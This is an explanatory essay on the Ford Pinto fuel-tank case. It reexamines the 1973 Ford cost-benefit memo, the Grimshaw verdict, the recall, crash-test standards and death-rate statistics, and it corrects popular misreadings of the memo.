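# The Ford Pinto Case and the Punishment of Written Risk Calculations

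## The car, the fires and the accusation

The Ford Pinto was a subcompact car sold in North America from 1970 to 1980. Ford built a little over three million of them. The fuel tank sat close behind the rear axle, and in some rear-end collisions it broke open and the car burned. In 1977 a magazine accused Ford of knowing about the danger before it sold the first Pinto, and of leaving the tank unchanged because it had calculated that the deaths would cost less than the repair. A huge jury award, a recall and a criminal trial followed. Business ethics teachers have since used the story as the standard example of a company putting a price on its customers' lives.

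Researchers who later reexamined the documents found that much of the story was wrong, though they did not clear Ford of trading safety against cost. The case matters beyond Ford because so much of the anger was directed at a written calculation. Anyone who runs a dangerous technology, including AI developers, has to accept some risks and decide whether to write down which ones they accept and why.

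### A car built in a hurry

Ford began planning the Pinto in the summer of 1967, when Volkswagen and the Japanese makers were doing well in America with small cars. Ford's leaders disagreed about whether to compete. According to *Pinto Madness*, the 1977 Mother Jones article that made the accusation, Ford's president Semon Knudsen wanted to leave small cars to the importers because Ford earned good money on larger ones. Lee Iacocca, the executive who had made his name with the Mustang, thought the importers would then take the whole subcompact market. Iacocca won, and Ford's board approved the project in January 1969. Production began in August 1970, and the car went on sale on 11 September.

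According to Mother Jones, a new model normally took about 43 months from conception to production, and Ford gave the Pinto just under 25. Ford saved the time largely by overlapping design with tooling, the making of the machines that stamp and grind metal into car parts. Tooling takes about 18 months and can't be shortened, and carmakers usually waited to start it until the design had nearly settled. So when a crash test revealed a weakness in the rear of the Pinto, fixing it could mean changing machines that Ford had already ordered or built.

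The figure of 25 months depends on the starting date. Counting back from August 1970 gives July 1968, about a year after planning began. Measured from the summer of 1967, development took roughly three years, which is still fast but less exceptional than the usual comparison suggests.

Iacocca also required that the car weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. People at Ford called these "the limits of 2,000", and an engineer who spoke anonymously to Mother Jones said that Iacocca enforced them strictly. He said subcompact buyers were so sensitive to price that an extra $25 in production cost could make a model uncompetitive. The cheapest Pinto cost $1,850, and the lightest weighed 2,015 pounds, 15 over the limit. Under these limits, an engineer who wanted to add even a one-pound, one-dollar part had to justify it against everything else in the car.

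### Where the tank sat

Tamura (1981) described the car's layout in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, the California Court of Appeal's opinion on Ford's challenge to a jury verdict. In such an appeal, judges must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side that won at trial, so the opinion mostly leaves out Ford's version of disputed points.

The Pinto's engine drove the rear wheels through a solid axle. The differential housing, a bulge in the middle of the axle, held the gears that passed power to the two wheels. It had an exposed flange and a line of exposed bolt heads, and the fuel tank hung just behind it. Only 9 or 10 inches of "crush space", the part of the car that can crumple and absorb a blow, separated the axle from the bumper. Tamura described the bumper as little more than a chrome strip, and the rear of the body had none of the lengthwise reinforcing members that Ford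 fitted to its cars overseas.

A hard enough blow from behind could crush the back of the car and push the tank forward onto bolts that could puncture it. The filler pipe, which runs from the fuel cap to the tank, could also pull loose and leave a hole. In at least one of Ford's tests, the seams between the wheel wells and the floor split and fuel entered the passenger compartment. A spark from scraping metal could then ignite the fuel.

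European and Japanese makers of small cars preferred to put the fuel tank above the axle, and Ford did so on the Capri, which it sold in Europe. American makers usually put it behind the axle. The higher position took up luggage space and did not suit a hatchback or a station wagon. One Ford engineer told Mother Jones that trunk space mattered, not safety, and that a Pinto with a Capri-type tank could fit only one set of golf clubs in the trunk.

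### From the first fires to the last appeal

On 28 May 1972 Lilly Gray was driving a six-month-old Pinto on a freeway near San Bernardino, California, with 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw beside her. The car stalled in the middle lane. A Ford Galaxie hit it from behind, and the Pinto caught fire at once. The Galaxie was travelling at between 28 and 37 miles per hour in Tamura's account and above 50 in Ford's. Gray died a few days later. Grimshaw survived with severe burns to his face and body, and he and Gray's family sued Ford.

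From 1973, Ford's recall office received reports of Pintos that had burned after low-speed rear-end collisions. Recall reviewers went through the reports twice and saw nothing that called for action. Also in 1973, two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, wrote "Fatalities Associated with Crash Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires", a short report for use against a proposed government rule on fuel leakage. Most people know it as the Pinto memo. The name "1973 Ford analysis" is plainer and includes the date, which matters because Ford had by then been selling the car for more than two years.

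The first significant public complaint came in April 1974, when the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to recall the Pinto. NHTSA is the federal agency that writes car safety rules and can order recalls. Lawyers had told the group about three deaths and four serious injuries, but NHTSA thought this was too little evidence to justify an investigation. According to *Ford Pinto Fuel-Fed Fires*, the group's own history of the affair, the petition languished at the agency until 1977.

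In August 1977, Mother Jones published "Pinto Madness" by Mark Dowie, whom Denison University's *A Life of Trouble* describes as a novice journalist at the time. Dowie worked from papers in the Center's files, and the lawyers suing Ford over the San Bernardino crash gave him a copy of the 1973 Ford analysis before their case came to trial. Lawsuits by then seriously threatened the privacy of Ford's records, because in discovery, the pretrial stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its people under oath. A Ford safety engineer complained to the magazine that every lawyer in the country seemed to want sworn testimony from the engineers who had worked on the Pinto.

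Dowie and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader held a press conference in Washington on 10 August, and the Center resubmitted its petition. NHTSA opened an investigation the next day.

In February 1978, the jury in the Grimshaw case awarded about $2.5 million to Grimshaw and about $560,000 to Gray's family as compensation. It also awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. According to the Center for Auto Safety, the jurors chose that sum because it was just above the $124 million that Ford had earned on the Pinto. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. The Center also partly credits publicity from the case for the renewed petition, but the verdict cannot have prompted the investigation, which had begun six months earlier.

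On 8 May 1978 NHTSA announced an initial finding that the 1971–1976 Pintos had a safety defect. Ford was due to contest this at a public hearing in mid-June, but on 9 June it agreed to recall 1.5 million Pintos and 30,000 examples of the Mercury Bobcat, a near-identical car that it sold under another badge. In recall papers that NHTSA (2011) later placed on a public file, Ford told the agency that it was acting "despite our disagreement" with the finding, and estimated that 1.4 million of the cars were still in use. The repair added a longer filler pipe with a better seal, and a plastic shield between the tank and the axle. Ford told owners that this would make a dangerous leak much less likely but would not bring the older cars up to the standard of the 1977 model.

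Dealers did not have the recall parts until September. On 10 August 1978 a van hit a 1973 Pinto from behind in northern Indiana, and the three teenage girls inside burned to death. A grand jury in Elkhart indicted Ford for reckless homicide, the first time an American carmaker had faced that charge over a faulty design. Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago who wrote about the prosecution in 1980, described a steady release of publicity against Ford before the trial, much of it about the car's rushed development and its limits of 2,000 pounds and $2,000. Ford feared that local jurors would be prejudiced and persuaded the court to move the case about fifty miles to the small town of Winamac. The jury there acquitted the company on 13 March 1980.

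In the Grimshaw case, the California Court of Appeal rejected Ford's appeal on 29 May 1981 and let the $3.5 million award stand.

### The accusation at full strength

The conventional account, the version of events that most people know, goes like this. Ford wanted a cheap small car quickly. Its engineers learned from crash tests, before production, that the tank would rupture in ordinary rear-end collisions. They also knew of remedies, among them a plastic baffle that cost a dollar and a rubber bladder for the inside of the tank that cost $5.08, and Ford held the patent on a safer type of tank. Managers turned the remedies down because the tooling was under way and the weight and cost limits left no room. For eight years afterwards the company lobbied against the federal rule that would have forced a change. It did all this because it had compared the price of a repair, $11 a car, with the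 price of the deaths, and found the deaths cheaper. Mother Jones estimated that between 500 and 900 people had died who would otherwise have escaped serious injury. (NHTSA's investigators later counted 27 deaths in rear-impact Pinto fires up to the middle of 1977.)

Much of the accusation against Ford would stand without the memo and its $11 calculation. A former Ford executive who had run the crash tests testified that top management went ahead with the car knowing that the tank was a problem and that repairs were cheap. A jury and an appeals court both accepted the core of the charge.

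The calculation nonetheless made the story famous. Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a measure with the money value of the harm it would prevent. For a safety part, the analyst multiplies the price per car by the number of cars, then multiplies the deaths and injuries the part would prevent by a sum for each, and recommends the part if the second total is larger. Economists call the sum for a death the value of a statistical life. Suppose a part cuts each driver's chance of dying by one in 100,000, and 100,000 drivers would each pay $2 for it. Together they would pay $200,000 to prevent, on average, one death among them, so $200,000 is the value of a statistical life. It is a value for reducing a small risk to many people, not a price on a particular person, though a burned child's family might understandably hear it that way.

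Mother Jones described two calculations. One was Ford's 1973 analysis, which the article said Ford had attached to a letter to the Department of Transportation arguing against a regulation. The other was a private calculation by Ford's accountants that settling lawsuits would cost less than changing the assembly lines. The article cited no document for this second calculation. Retellings merged the two. In the Center for Auto Safety's version, internal Ford papers included a study suggesting that it would be "cheaper" to pay for deaths and injuries than to modify the tank. By 1980, Ford faced a similar charge over another problem. The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive recall of Ford cars asked by Nader, others* reported that Nader, the Center and Mother Jones were demanding another huge recall because Ford had supposedly known about the problem since 1971 and could have fixed it for three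 cents a car.

The main reappraisals came later. In "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991), Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined the trial record and rejected several popular beliefs about the memo, but found it plausible that Ford had refused about $9 worth of improvements per car because of their cost. In *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, Lee and Ermann (1999) drew on original documents and interviews to argue that nobody at Ford ever decided to sell an unsafe car, and that the Pinto resulted from the routine work of separate departments. John Danley, a philosopher of business ethics, built on Schwartz's work and asked what safety standard anyone could fairly have held Ford to.

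The disagreement with the conventional account is about risk acceptance, which means going ahead despite a known risk. Every carmaker does this, because nobody can build a car that protects its passengers in every crash. But engineers can accept a risk without calculating anything, and designers may never see the trade-offs that analysts calculate. So the existence of Ford's 1973 analysis does not by itself show that anyone used it, or anything like it, to design the car.

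Dowie wrote that other companies also put a money value on life, and that Ford alone had been "careless enough" to let outsiders see the figures. An executive at another firm could read that as a reason to make safer products or to keep better control of the paperwork. Two questions are therefore whether a written calculation decided the Pinto's design, and what companies do after they have watched juries and the public punish one of them for writing such a calculation down.

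## What the 1973 memo calculated

Grush and Saunby wrote their report for Ford's Environmental and Safety Engineering division. It is a few pages long and is known almost entirely for one table, which compares the benefits of a proposed fuel-leakage rule with its cost. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reprints that table with every figure, so anyone can redo the calculation.

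The two analysts estimated that the rule would prevent 180 deaths by fire, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires a year. They assigned a dollar value to each, then multiplied the price of the extra hardware by the number of cars and light trucks sold in a year.

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer burn deaths | 180 | $200,000 | $36,000,000 |
| Fewer serious burn injuries | 180 | $67,000 | $12,060,000 |
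| Fewer burned vehicles | 2,100 | $700 | $1,470,000 |
| Total benefit | | | $49,530,000 |
| Hardware for cars | 11,000,000 | $11 | $121,000,000 |
| Hardware for light trucks | 1,500,000 | $11 | $16,500,000 |
| Total cost | | | $137,500,000 |

On these figures, the rule would cost nearly three times the value of the harm it prevented. For each of the 12.5 million vehicles, the hardware would cost $11 and avoid an average of about $3.96 in harm. So at Grush and Saunby's values, a part that did the same job for less than $3.96 would have been worth fitting.

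The calculation would have supported the rule only if Grush and Saunby had valued a death above about $689,000, more than three times the value they used. The hardware would prevent one death for roughly every 69,400 vehicles, and fitting that many vehicles at $11 each costs about $764,000. The same money would also prevent one serious injury, worth $67,000, and about a dozen vehicle fires, worth some $8,000 together. Subtracting those leaves about $689,000. If the value of an injury were raised in the same proportion as the value of a death, the threshold would drop to about $566,000.

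The table compares one year's harm with one year's sales. This is fair in the long run, because the part goes on preventing deaths until owners scrap their cars. But the comparison ignores the fact that buyers pay for the part at once, while the benefit arrives over the next decade or so. Allowing for that delay would make the rule look slightly worse.

### Where the $200,000 came from

Ford took its figure for the cost of a death from a 1972 NHTSA study of what road accidents cost the country. The study put the cost at $200,725, which Grush and Saunby rounded down to $200,000. Of NHTSA's figure, $173,300 was lost production, meaning the work the victim would otherwise have done. The agency allowed $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering and $900 for the funeral, and the rest covered items such as insurance administration, property damage and hospital care.

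Economists call this the human-capital approach. It differs from the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay to lower their own risk of death. A retired woman produces little measurable economic output, but she may be willing to pay a good deal to stay alive. Values based on what people will pay are usually far higher.

American regulators have since changed methods. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which covers NHTSA and which the department updates each year for prices and incomes, gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Consumer prices rose about 7.7-fold between 1972 and 2025, on the index that the Minneapolis Fed tabulates, so $14.2 million is about $1.84 million in 1972 dollars, or about nine times the value that Grush and Saunby used.

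If each death is valued at $1.84 million and everything else in the table is unchanged, the benefits come to about $345 million, or nearly $28 a vehicle. That is about two and a half times the rule's cost, reversing the memo's conclusion.

This is a harsh test to apply to 1973, though, because Americans had lower real incomes in 1972. People with less money pay less to avoid a small risk, so correcting for prices alone overstates what they would have paid. Suppose their lower incomes cut the price-corrected figure to two-fifths, about $737,000. The benefits would then exceed the costs by only about $9 million. The modern method would still favour the rule, but an error in one of the other inputs could reverse the result.

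Those other inputs were forecasts. NHTSA later studied the actual effects of the complete fuel-system standard, which included front, side and rear crash tests as well as the rollover test. In 1983 it estimated that the standard was preventing 400 deaths a year and adding $8.50 to the cost of owning and running a car. In 1990 it found fewer fires in car crashes but no effect on deaths, and put the cost at $9.70 a car. Prices had more than doubled between 1972 and 1983, so Ford's $11 for the rollover requirement alone looks too high in hindsight. But the 1990 finding suggests that the estimate of 180 lives saved a year may also have been too high, and that error would have favoured the rule.

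### A rule about rollovers, for every maker's vehicles

According to its heading, the table covers fuel leakage in "the Static Rollover Test", in which technicians slowly turn a vehicle onto its side, its roof and its other side, and measure how much fuel escapes. (The heading assigns the test to federal safety standard 208, although the fuel-system rule that Ford was contesting is Standard 301.) The complaint about the Pinto concerned rear-end collisions, but the $11 in what people call "the $11 repair" was an estimate for hardware to limit leaks from overturned vehicles. Nobody had calculated it as the cost of protecting a Pinto's tank from the bolts on the axle.

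The table covered 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks. Eleven million is more than three times the number of Pintos Ford ever built, and roughly the number of cars all manufacturers together sold in the United States in a single year. The total included cars from General Motors, Chrysler and every other manufacturer, as well as Ford's own.

Grush and Saunby also did not estimate what Ford would pay to burned customers. They added up losses to society as a whole. The closest item to a lawsuit cost is $3,000 for legal and court costs, which is part of NHTSA's value for a death. The table has none of the other numbers a company would have needed to work out its own exposure: how many victims would sue, how often they would win, what juries would award, and how many sales the company would lose because of the publicity.

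Gary Schwartz set out most of this in his 1991 article. Overlawyered's *About auto litigation* (1999), a short web essay, summarizes his correction. It says the memo covered American cars in general, dealt with rollovers, and left out legal liability. The memo put a value on life because the federal regulators who would read it did so, and it used the figure from their documents. The website is critical of American lawsuits, but the table confirms its points about the vehicles and rollovers, and NHTSA's 1972 study confirms its point about the value of life.

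The memo was meant for the regulator, which explains a good deal about it. Before an American agency adopts a rule of this kind, it has to publish a proposal and take comments. A carmaker that thinks a rule is too expensive will try to prove it in the agency's own units. Grush and Saunby's table made that kind of argument, but NHTSA adopted the rollover test anyway and applied it to passenger cars from the 1976 model year, a year before the rear-impact test took effect.

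### Why the dates rule out the usual story

The NHTSA values in the table date from 1972, when the Pinto had been on sale for more than a year, and the report was written after the Grimshaw crash. Ford's engineers therefore could not have used either one when they decided to put the fuel tank behind the axle.

A defender of the conventional account could argue that the memo affected Pintos built after it was written. Ford built roughly another million before it changed the car for the 1977 model, and its recall office began to hear of burned cars in 1973, the year of the memo. A calculation showing that fuel safety cost more than it was worth might have helped persuade managers to leave those later cars unchanged. The dates allow this, but the calculation was about rollovers in all manufacturers' vehicles, and nothing in the memo indicates that anyone at Ford used it to decide what to do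 about rear-end collisions in one model. Other Ford papers, which did price changes to the company's own fuel systems, are better evidence for this version of the charge.

### How it became "the Pinto memo"

The press covered the Pinto's fuel tank before it covered the calculation. Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites a Washington Post story from 30 December 1976, headlined "Auto Maker Shuns Safer Gas Tank". The following summer, Dowie's article in Mother Jones attributed Ford's delay to an internal cost-benefit analysis showing that earlier changes would not be profitable.

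The magazine printed the table separately as "$11 vs. a Burn Death". It copied the figures correctly and kept the heading, which included the word "rollover", but the setting misled readers. Someone who had just read several pages about Pintos exploding in rear-end collisions, and then saw burn deaths at $200,000 next to an $11 part, would hardly stop to ask which test the heading referred to or how Ford could sell 11 million Pintos. The word "profitable" misled them further, because Grush and Saunby had compared costs and benefits to the whole country rather than Ford's earnings and expenses.

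Ford answered on 9 September 1977 with a press release attributed to Herbert Misch, its vice president for environmental and safety engineering. According to Danley, the release gave quite different statistics, based on NHTSA's data. The CBS programme *60 Minutes* covered the case on 11 June 1978, two days after Ford had agreed to the recall.

Business ethics was then becoming a university subject with its own journals and textbooks, and the Pinto case suited it well. Danley lists an article on the case by the philosopher Richard De George in the first issue of the *Business and Professional Ethics Journal* in 1981, and another by W. Michael Hoffman in a 1984 textbook. Some later teaching material relied on Dowie's article for more than its account of the fires. The chapter *1978: Ford Pinto Recall*, from a textbook of about 2006, cites a 1994 reprint of the article for the whole history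 of cost-benefit analysis at Ford. It repeats his claims that Robert McNamara brought the method to Ford before he became Secretary of Defense, and that Ford's managers reached an informal understanding with federal officials in 1966 that carmakers could use it for safety decisions. These claims may well be true, but students were learning about Ford's decision-making from the magazine that had accused the company.

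An article on the memo at Dummies, the website of the how-to books, changes the 11 million cars to "11 million Pintos" and multiplies them by $11 to get a recall cost of $121 million. It leaves out the light trucks, which would have revealed the mistake. It also says the memo went to all of Ford's senior management and reached the magazine as a stolen copy. In fact, Grush and Saunby wrote it for a government agency, and Dowie got his copy from lawyers in the San Bernardino case.

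Schwartz's correction has spread more slowly, and it too has been distorted. In about 2010 a columnist at the trade publication WardsAuto mentioned exploding Pintos while writing about sudden acceleration in Toyotas. A Ford manager who did not want to be named contacted him to say that the exploding Pinto was a myth and that Schwartz had disproved it. The columnist then told his readers that he had perpetuated an inaccuracy. Schwartz had corrected the number of deaths and the meaning of the memo, but he did not claim that Pintos never burned or clear Ford of refusing improvements because of their cost. Calling the exploding Pinto a myth misrepresents his article about as much as the phrase "11 million Pintos" misrepresents the memo's table.

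The memo is still used in classrooms. Oxford University Press' *Cost-benefit analysis*, a page of links for ethics students, calls it the infamous memo that Ford sent to NHTSA, correctly naming the recipient. The page links to a copy kept by the Center for Auto Safety, the consumer group that first petitioned for a recall. The group still presents it under the title *Ford Pinto Cost/Benefit Memo*.

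### What critics can still say against it

People who accept every one of Schwartz's corrections can still argue that the memo reflects badly on Ford, because even a misdescribed document can show how a company reasons. Ford's safety staff believed that a rule would save 180 people a year from burning to death, weighed those lives against a cost of $11 a vehicle, and told the government to leave the vehicles as they were. These critics may doubt that Ford reasoned more generously in private.

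This is partly right. Ford also objected to a tougher rear-impact test, so the rollover table was part of a wider resistance to spending money on fuel systems. Because the table counts harm to everyone, it probably gives safety more weight than a count of Ford's own losses would have, at least before juries began awarding punitive damages on the scale of the Grimshaw verdict. If Ford thought $11 was too much even with all of society's losses included, counting only its own would have made the spending look worse.

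The argument is, however, weak evidence about the design of the Pinto. People writing to a regulator choose arguments they expect it to accept, and NHTSA had published dollar values for deaths and injuries. If Lee and Ermann are right about Ford's separate departments, it is also risky to infer what the design engineers thought from a paper by the safety analysts. The memo is better evidence of what Ford thought it respectable to argue in 1973. An engineer at General Motors did a similar calculation that year.

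Ford took the $200,000 from NHTSA, so the charge that it made up a low value for its customers' lives is wrong, but the figure was not necessarily a good one. Nearly nine-tenths of it was lost production, and the whole recommendation depended on it. Grush and Saunby could have shown that the answer changed at $689,000 and left the agency to judge whether a life was worth more than that. Instead, the table has a single value and a single result, and a reader who doesn't do the division will not see how much the result depends on that value.

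The table estimates that the rule would prevent 180 deaths and 180 serious burns. An exact match would be a coincidence, so the figures suggest a rule of thumb. At $67,000 per injury, the benefits would have equalled the costs if the rule had prevented about 1,500 serious injuries instead of 180, or a little over eight for every death. The table does not show whether that many people survived rollover fires with severe burns.

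Some critics would say that nobody may weigh a burned child against the price of a part. That objection applies to NHTSA as much as to Ford, and also to the courts. Two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury, the California Supreme Court decided *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a case about when a product's design is defective. *Polishing up the Pinto* quotes Schwartz's view that the ruling "actually encourages manufacturers to consider such trade-offs", because society gains when they strike the right balance between a design's advantages and its dangers. The public was therefore about to condemn Ford for the kind of comparison that the law encouraged manufacturers to make. People can consistently condemn both Ford and the law, but then they need another way to decide how much safety a $2,000 car should have.

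The averaging in the table is a more practical problem. The $3.96 is the average benefit per vehicle across the entire American market, from large sedans to light trucks. The same part would have brought a larger benefit in a model that leaked more easily than most, and a smaller one in a safer model. Averages are reasonable in an argument about an industry-wide rule, but an engineer could not use them to determine whether a particular car needed a better fuel system. The engineer would need to know how that car performed in crashes and how often people burned in it.

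## How dangerous the Pinto was: crash tests and accident data

Ford's engineers knew from crash tests that a blow from behind could open the Pinto's fuel tank. It is harder to establish how often this killed people, or whether it killed more people in Pintos than in other small cars. Crash tests alone can't answer these questions, because a test may resemble very few of the crashes that owners have.

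### Ford's own tests

According to Mother Jones, Ford ran eleven rear-end crash tests before production began, at an average of 31 miles per hour, and the fuel tank ruptured in eight of them. Engineers had modified each of the three cars whose tanks survived. One had a plastic baffle between the tank and the axle, another a piece of steel between the tank and the bumper, and the third a rubber bladder inside the tank. Dennis Gioia, who coordinated Ford's recalls when the first reports of burned Pintos came in, gave the same totals in 1992, though he may have taken them from Mother Jones.

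The three survivors are important because they show that fairly small additions could keep the fuel in. Some engineers doubted that the additions would work outside a test. In one series that Lee and Ermann describe, Pintos with pliable, foam-like tanks did not leak at 30 miles per hour, but some of Ford's people feared that such a tank might melt. (The price of the alternatives became an issue in court.)

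The magazine's claim that Ford ran all eleven tests before production is doubtful. The magazine itself dated one successful test of the bladder to 15 January 1971, four months after the Pinto went on sale, and that test may have been one of the eleven.

Ford had warnings before the launch, but they came from prototypes and modified Mavericks, a slightly larger Ford. The textbook chapter *1978* describes three tests of cars with the tank moved to the rear. Technicians backed one into a wall at 17.8 miles per hour. The welds on the tank and in the floor split, the axle damaged the tank, the filler pipe pulled out, and the tank fell off. In the other two tests, a moving barrier hit the car at 21 miles per hour, and fuel escaped through a puncture or from where the filler pipe had been.

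Finished Pintos did no better. In November 1970 Ford towed one backwards into a wall at 21.5 mph and recorded "excessive fuel tank leakage". Lee and Ermann treat that as roughly equal to being hit by another car at 35 mph. They also note that the stated purpose was to develop a test procedure, and that nothing in Ford's reports suggests alarm, which may explain why nobody acted on the result.

### A moving barrier or a wall

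The standard for whether a leak at 21 miles per hour counted as a failure kept changing. The first federal rule on fuel systems, from 1967, covered only frontal crashes. In January 1969, while Ford was designing the Pinto, the government proposed a rear-end test in which a heavy block on wheels, called a moving barrier, would hit a stationary car at 20 miles per hour. Ford said publicly that it supported the proposal.

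In August 1970, the month Pinto production began, NHTSA replaced that proposal with a tougher one. The car would now travel backwards into a fixed barrier at 20 miles per hour, and carmakers would have 18 months to comply. NHTSA also announced a long-term goal of raising the speed to 30 miles per hour, and the whole industry objected.

Hitting a fixed wall damages a car much more than being hit by a moving barrier at the same speed. When a car hits a wall, all its energy of motion goes into crushing the car. When a moving barrier hits a standing car, the two roll forward together, so some of the energy remains as motion. If a 4,000-pound barrier, the weight the federal test later used, hits a 2,000-pound car and they don't bounce apart, the car absorbs two-thirds of the energy it would absorb by hitting a wall at the same speed. Because crushing energy rises with the square of speed, being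 hit by that barrier at 20 miles per hour does about as much damage as hitting a wall at 16 miles per hour.

| Test | Equivalent speed into a wall | Crushing energy (1969 proposal = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 proposal: moving barrier, 20 mph | 16 mph | 1.0 |
| 1970 proposal: wall, 20 mph | 20 mph | 1.5 |
| 1970 long-term goal: wall, 30 mph | 30 mph | 3.4 |
| Final rule for 1977 models: moving barrier, 30 mph | 24 mph | 2.3 |

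By the same calculation, Ford's November 1970 test involved about 70 percent more crushing energy than the test proposed in 1969, so a Pinto could fail Ford's test and still pass the proposed one. The prototypes' leaks are harder to excuse, because they occurred at only one mile per hour above the speed of a test that Ford had endorsed.

Three months after the August 1970 proposal, Ford decided that all its 1973 models would meet the 1969 version, which used a moving barrier at 20 miles per hour. Lee and Ermann write that no other manufacturer set itself such a standard. In October 1971 Ford considered several changes that might have improved the Pinto's results, but decided not to change the current cars until NHTSA settled on a rule. In 1973 it added "hat sections", lengthwise stiffeners, to the rear of the car. NHTSA issued its final rule the same year, with a moving barrier at 30 miles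 per hour, but applied it only from the 1977 model year.

Ford went further than the law required and further than its competitors did, but it chose the mildest test the government had proposed. Its commitment to meet that test did not cover the roughly 830,000 Pintos it had built by the end of 1972. No federal rear-impact standard ever applied to the cars Ford later recalled.

### The government's worst case

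NHTSA ran its own crash tests of 1971–1976 Pintos before it announced its defect finding in May 1978. Lee and Ermann describe how an engineer named Strickland and his group departed from the normal procedure. They hit the Pintos with a large and unusually rigid car instead of a moving barrier. They weighted its nose so that it would slide under the Pinto's bumper and hit as much of the tank as possible. They filled both cars' tanks to the top with gasoline instead of the nonflammable solvent testers normally used, and they switched on the striking car's headlights so that a broken bulb could ignite a leak. Two 1972 Pintos burst into flames in the tests.

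Strickland said he wanted to approximate the worst case on a real road. The conditions were realistic, since cars carry gasoline, people drive at night, and the nose of a car dips when the driver brakes hard. But most small cars of the time would have failed the 35 mph test. When someone later asked why the agency had forced a recall over it, the NHTSA engineer compared Ford to a shoplifter whose friends had got away with it.

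The comparison would be better if Ford had broken a rule, but American law does not require a violation for a product to be defective. *Polishing up the Pinto* notes that regulators often find defects in products that meet every federal standard. NHTSA found that the Pinto's tank and filler pipe created an unreasonable risk in rear-end collisions at low to moderate speed. A worst-case test is a sensible way to find out whether a car can burn, but it is a poor way to find out whether it burns more than other cars unless they go through the same test. Strickland's group tested only the Pinto and the Chevrolet Vega this way.

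Lit headlights and real gasoline also affect only whether a leak catches fire, not whether the tank leaks. In one of the agency's tests, according to the Center for Auto Safety, a 1976 Pinto lost its entire tankful in less than a minute after an impact at 30.31 miles per hour. The rule for 1977 models allowed about an ounce a minute. The car was from the last model year before the redesign, after three years of extra stiffening.

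Comparisons with other cars give mixed results. *Polishing up the Pinto* reports that the Vega, another cheap American small car of the period, passed rear-end fuel tests that the Pinto failed. But *How Dangerous Was the Ford Pinto?* (2022), a post on a car-safety blog, describes 1973 tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. The institute crashed other cars into the back of six 1973 models at 36 to 40 miles per hour: a Pinto, a Vega, an AMC Ambassador, a Plymouth Fury, an Opel 1900 and a Toyota Corona. All six leaked, but only the Toyota caught fire.

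These results are compatible. Hardly any 1973 fuel tank held at nearly 40 miles per hour. The accusation against the Pinto was that its tank failed at lower speeds, where a better tank would have survived, and a test at 36 to 40 miles per hour can't show that difference.

NHTSA left Pinto station wagons out of its defect finding. The wagon was nearly ten inches longer than the sedan, so the exclusion fits the idea that the space behind the axle mattered, though the agency may have had other reasons for it.

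### Five hundred deaths, or twenty-seven

Mother Jones claimed 500 to 900 burn deaths, while NHTSA found 27 in rear-end collisions with fire since 1970. The two figures are too far apart for both to be roughly right.

Production figures provide a check on the larger number. Adding up Ford's output year by year, without subtracting scrapped cars, gives about nine million car-years by mid-1977, where a car-year is one Pinto on the road for one year. In the mid-1970s, Pintos had about seven fatal accidents with fire per million cars each year, counting crashes from every direction. At that rate, there would have been about 60 such accidents in the whole period. Five hundred deaths would mean an average of about eight per accident, and 900 would mean more than fourteen, but the Pinto had only four seats. The early cars may have had a worse record than the mid-1970s rate implies, but not nearly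 bad enough to account for 500 deaths.

Some of the 27 people probably died from the impact rather than the fire, and others probably died in crashes that no affordable car could have made safe. NHTSA's investigators did not establish whether each victim would have survived without the fire, or whether the collision was so violent that even the best fuel system of 1977 would have failed. The government's national file of fatal accidents, which began in 1975, recorded that someone had died in a rear-end collision with a fire, but not whether the fire caused the death. According to the Center for Auto Safety's *Who Pays the Bill?*, the file has had a field for the most harmful event in each crash only since 1979.

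The figure also understates the harm. It leaves out people who survived with burns, such as Richard Grimshaw. The investigators had no national file for the years before 1975, so they could easily have missed cases. The count also stops in mid-1977, when most of the cars were still on the road. The Center for Auto Safety counted six more deaths in Pinto fires after rear impacts, including those of the three girls in Indiana, in the months between the recall agreement and the arrival of the parts.

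Lee and Ermann note that, by coincidence, people also attributed 27 deaths to a fault in the Pinto's transmission. Very few people remember the car for this fault, which could contribute to a collision after the car stalled.

### Safer than average, except from behind

A death count reveals little about how dangerous a car was without the number of those cars and the record of competing models. Gary Schwartz collected both for his 1991 article, and *Polishing up the Pinto* reports his figures in its notes.

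| Annual rate per million cars | Pinto | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents with fire, mid-1970s | 7.0 | 7.3 for subcompacts and compacts; 6.8 for all vehicles |
| Deaths in all kinds of accident, 1975 | about 299 | 327 for subcompacts |
| Deaths in all kinds of accident, 1976 | about 322 | 338 for subcompacts |
| Deaths in rear-end collisions with fire, 1975–1980 | 2.74 | 2.24 for other small cars |

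(The paper gives the Pinto's overall death rate as 8.7 percent below the subcompact average in 1975 and 4.7 percent below it in 1976, from which the 299 and 322 follow.)

On the first three lines, the Pinto looks average or slightly better. Its rate of fatal accidents with fire was the same as the Vega's, lower than Volkswagen's and Datsun's, and higher than Toyota's and the Dodge Colt's. The Volkswagen Beetle and the smallest Datsun had much worse overall death rates, and the paper remarks that nobody wrote "VW Madness". But subcompacts in general were not very safe. By the late 1970s, their occupants died at about twice the rate of people in full-sized cars.

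The last line, from Ford's own analysis, is less favourable. *Polishing up the Pinto* prints the rate as 2.74 a year "per million miles in operation", which must be a slip. If two million Pintos each covered 10,000 miles a year, that rate would mean about 55,000 deaths annually in rear-end Pinto fires, more than the roughly 45,000 people who died on all American roads in 1975. The figure makes sense as a rate per million cars, since it then predicts about 24 deaths over nine million car-years, close to the 27 that NHTSA found.

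Retellings have also misreported these numbers. The WardsAuto column that withdrew its remark about exploding Pintos presented the overall rates per million cars as deaths per year and reversed the comparison for rear-end fires.

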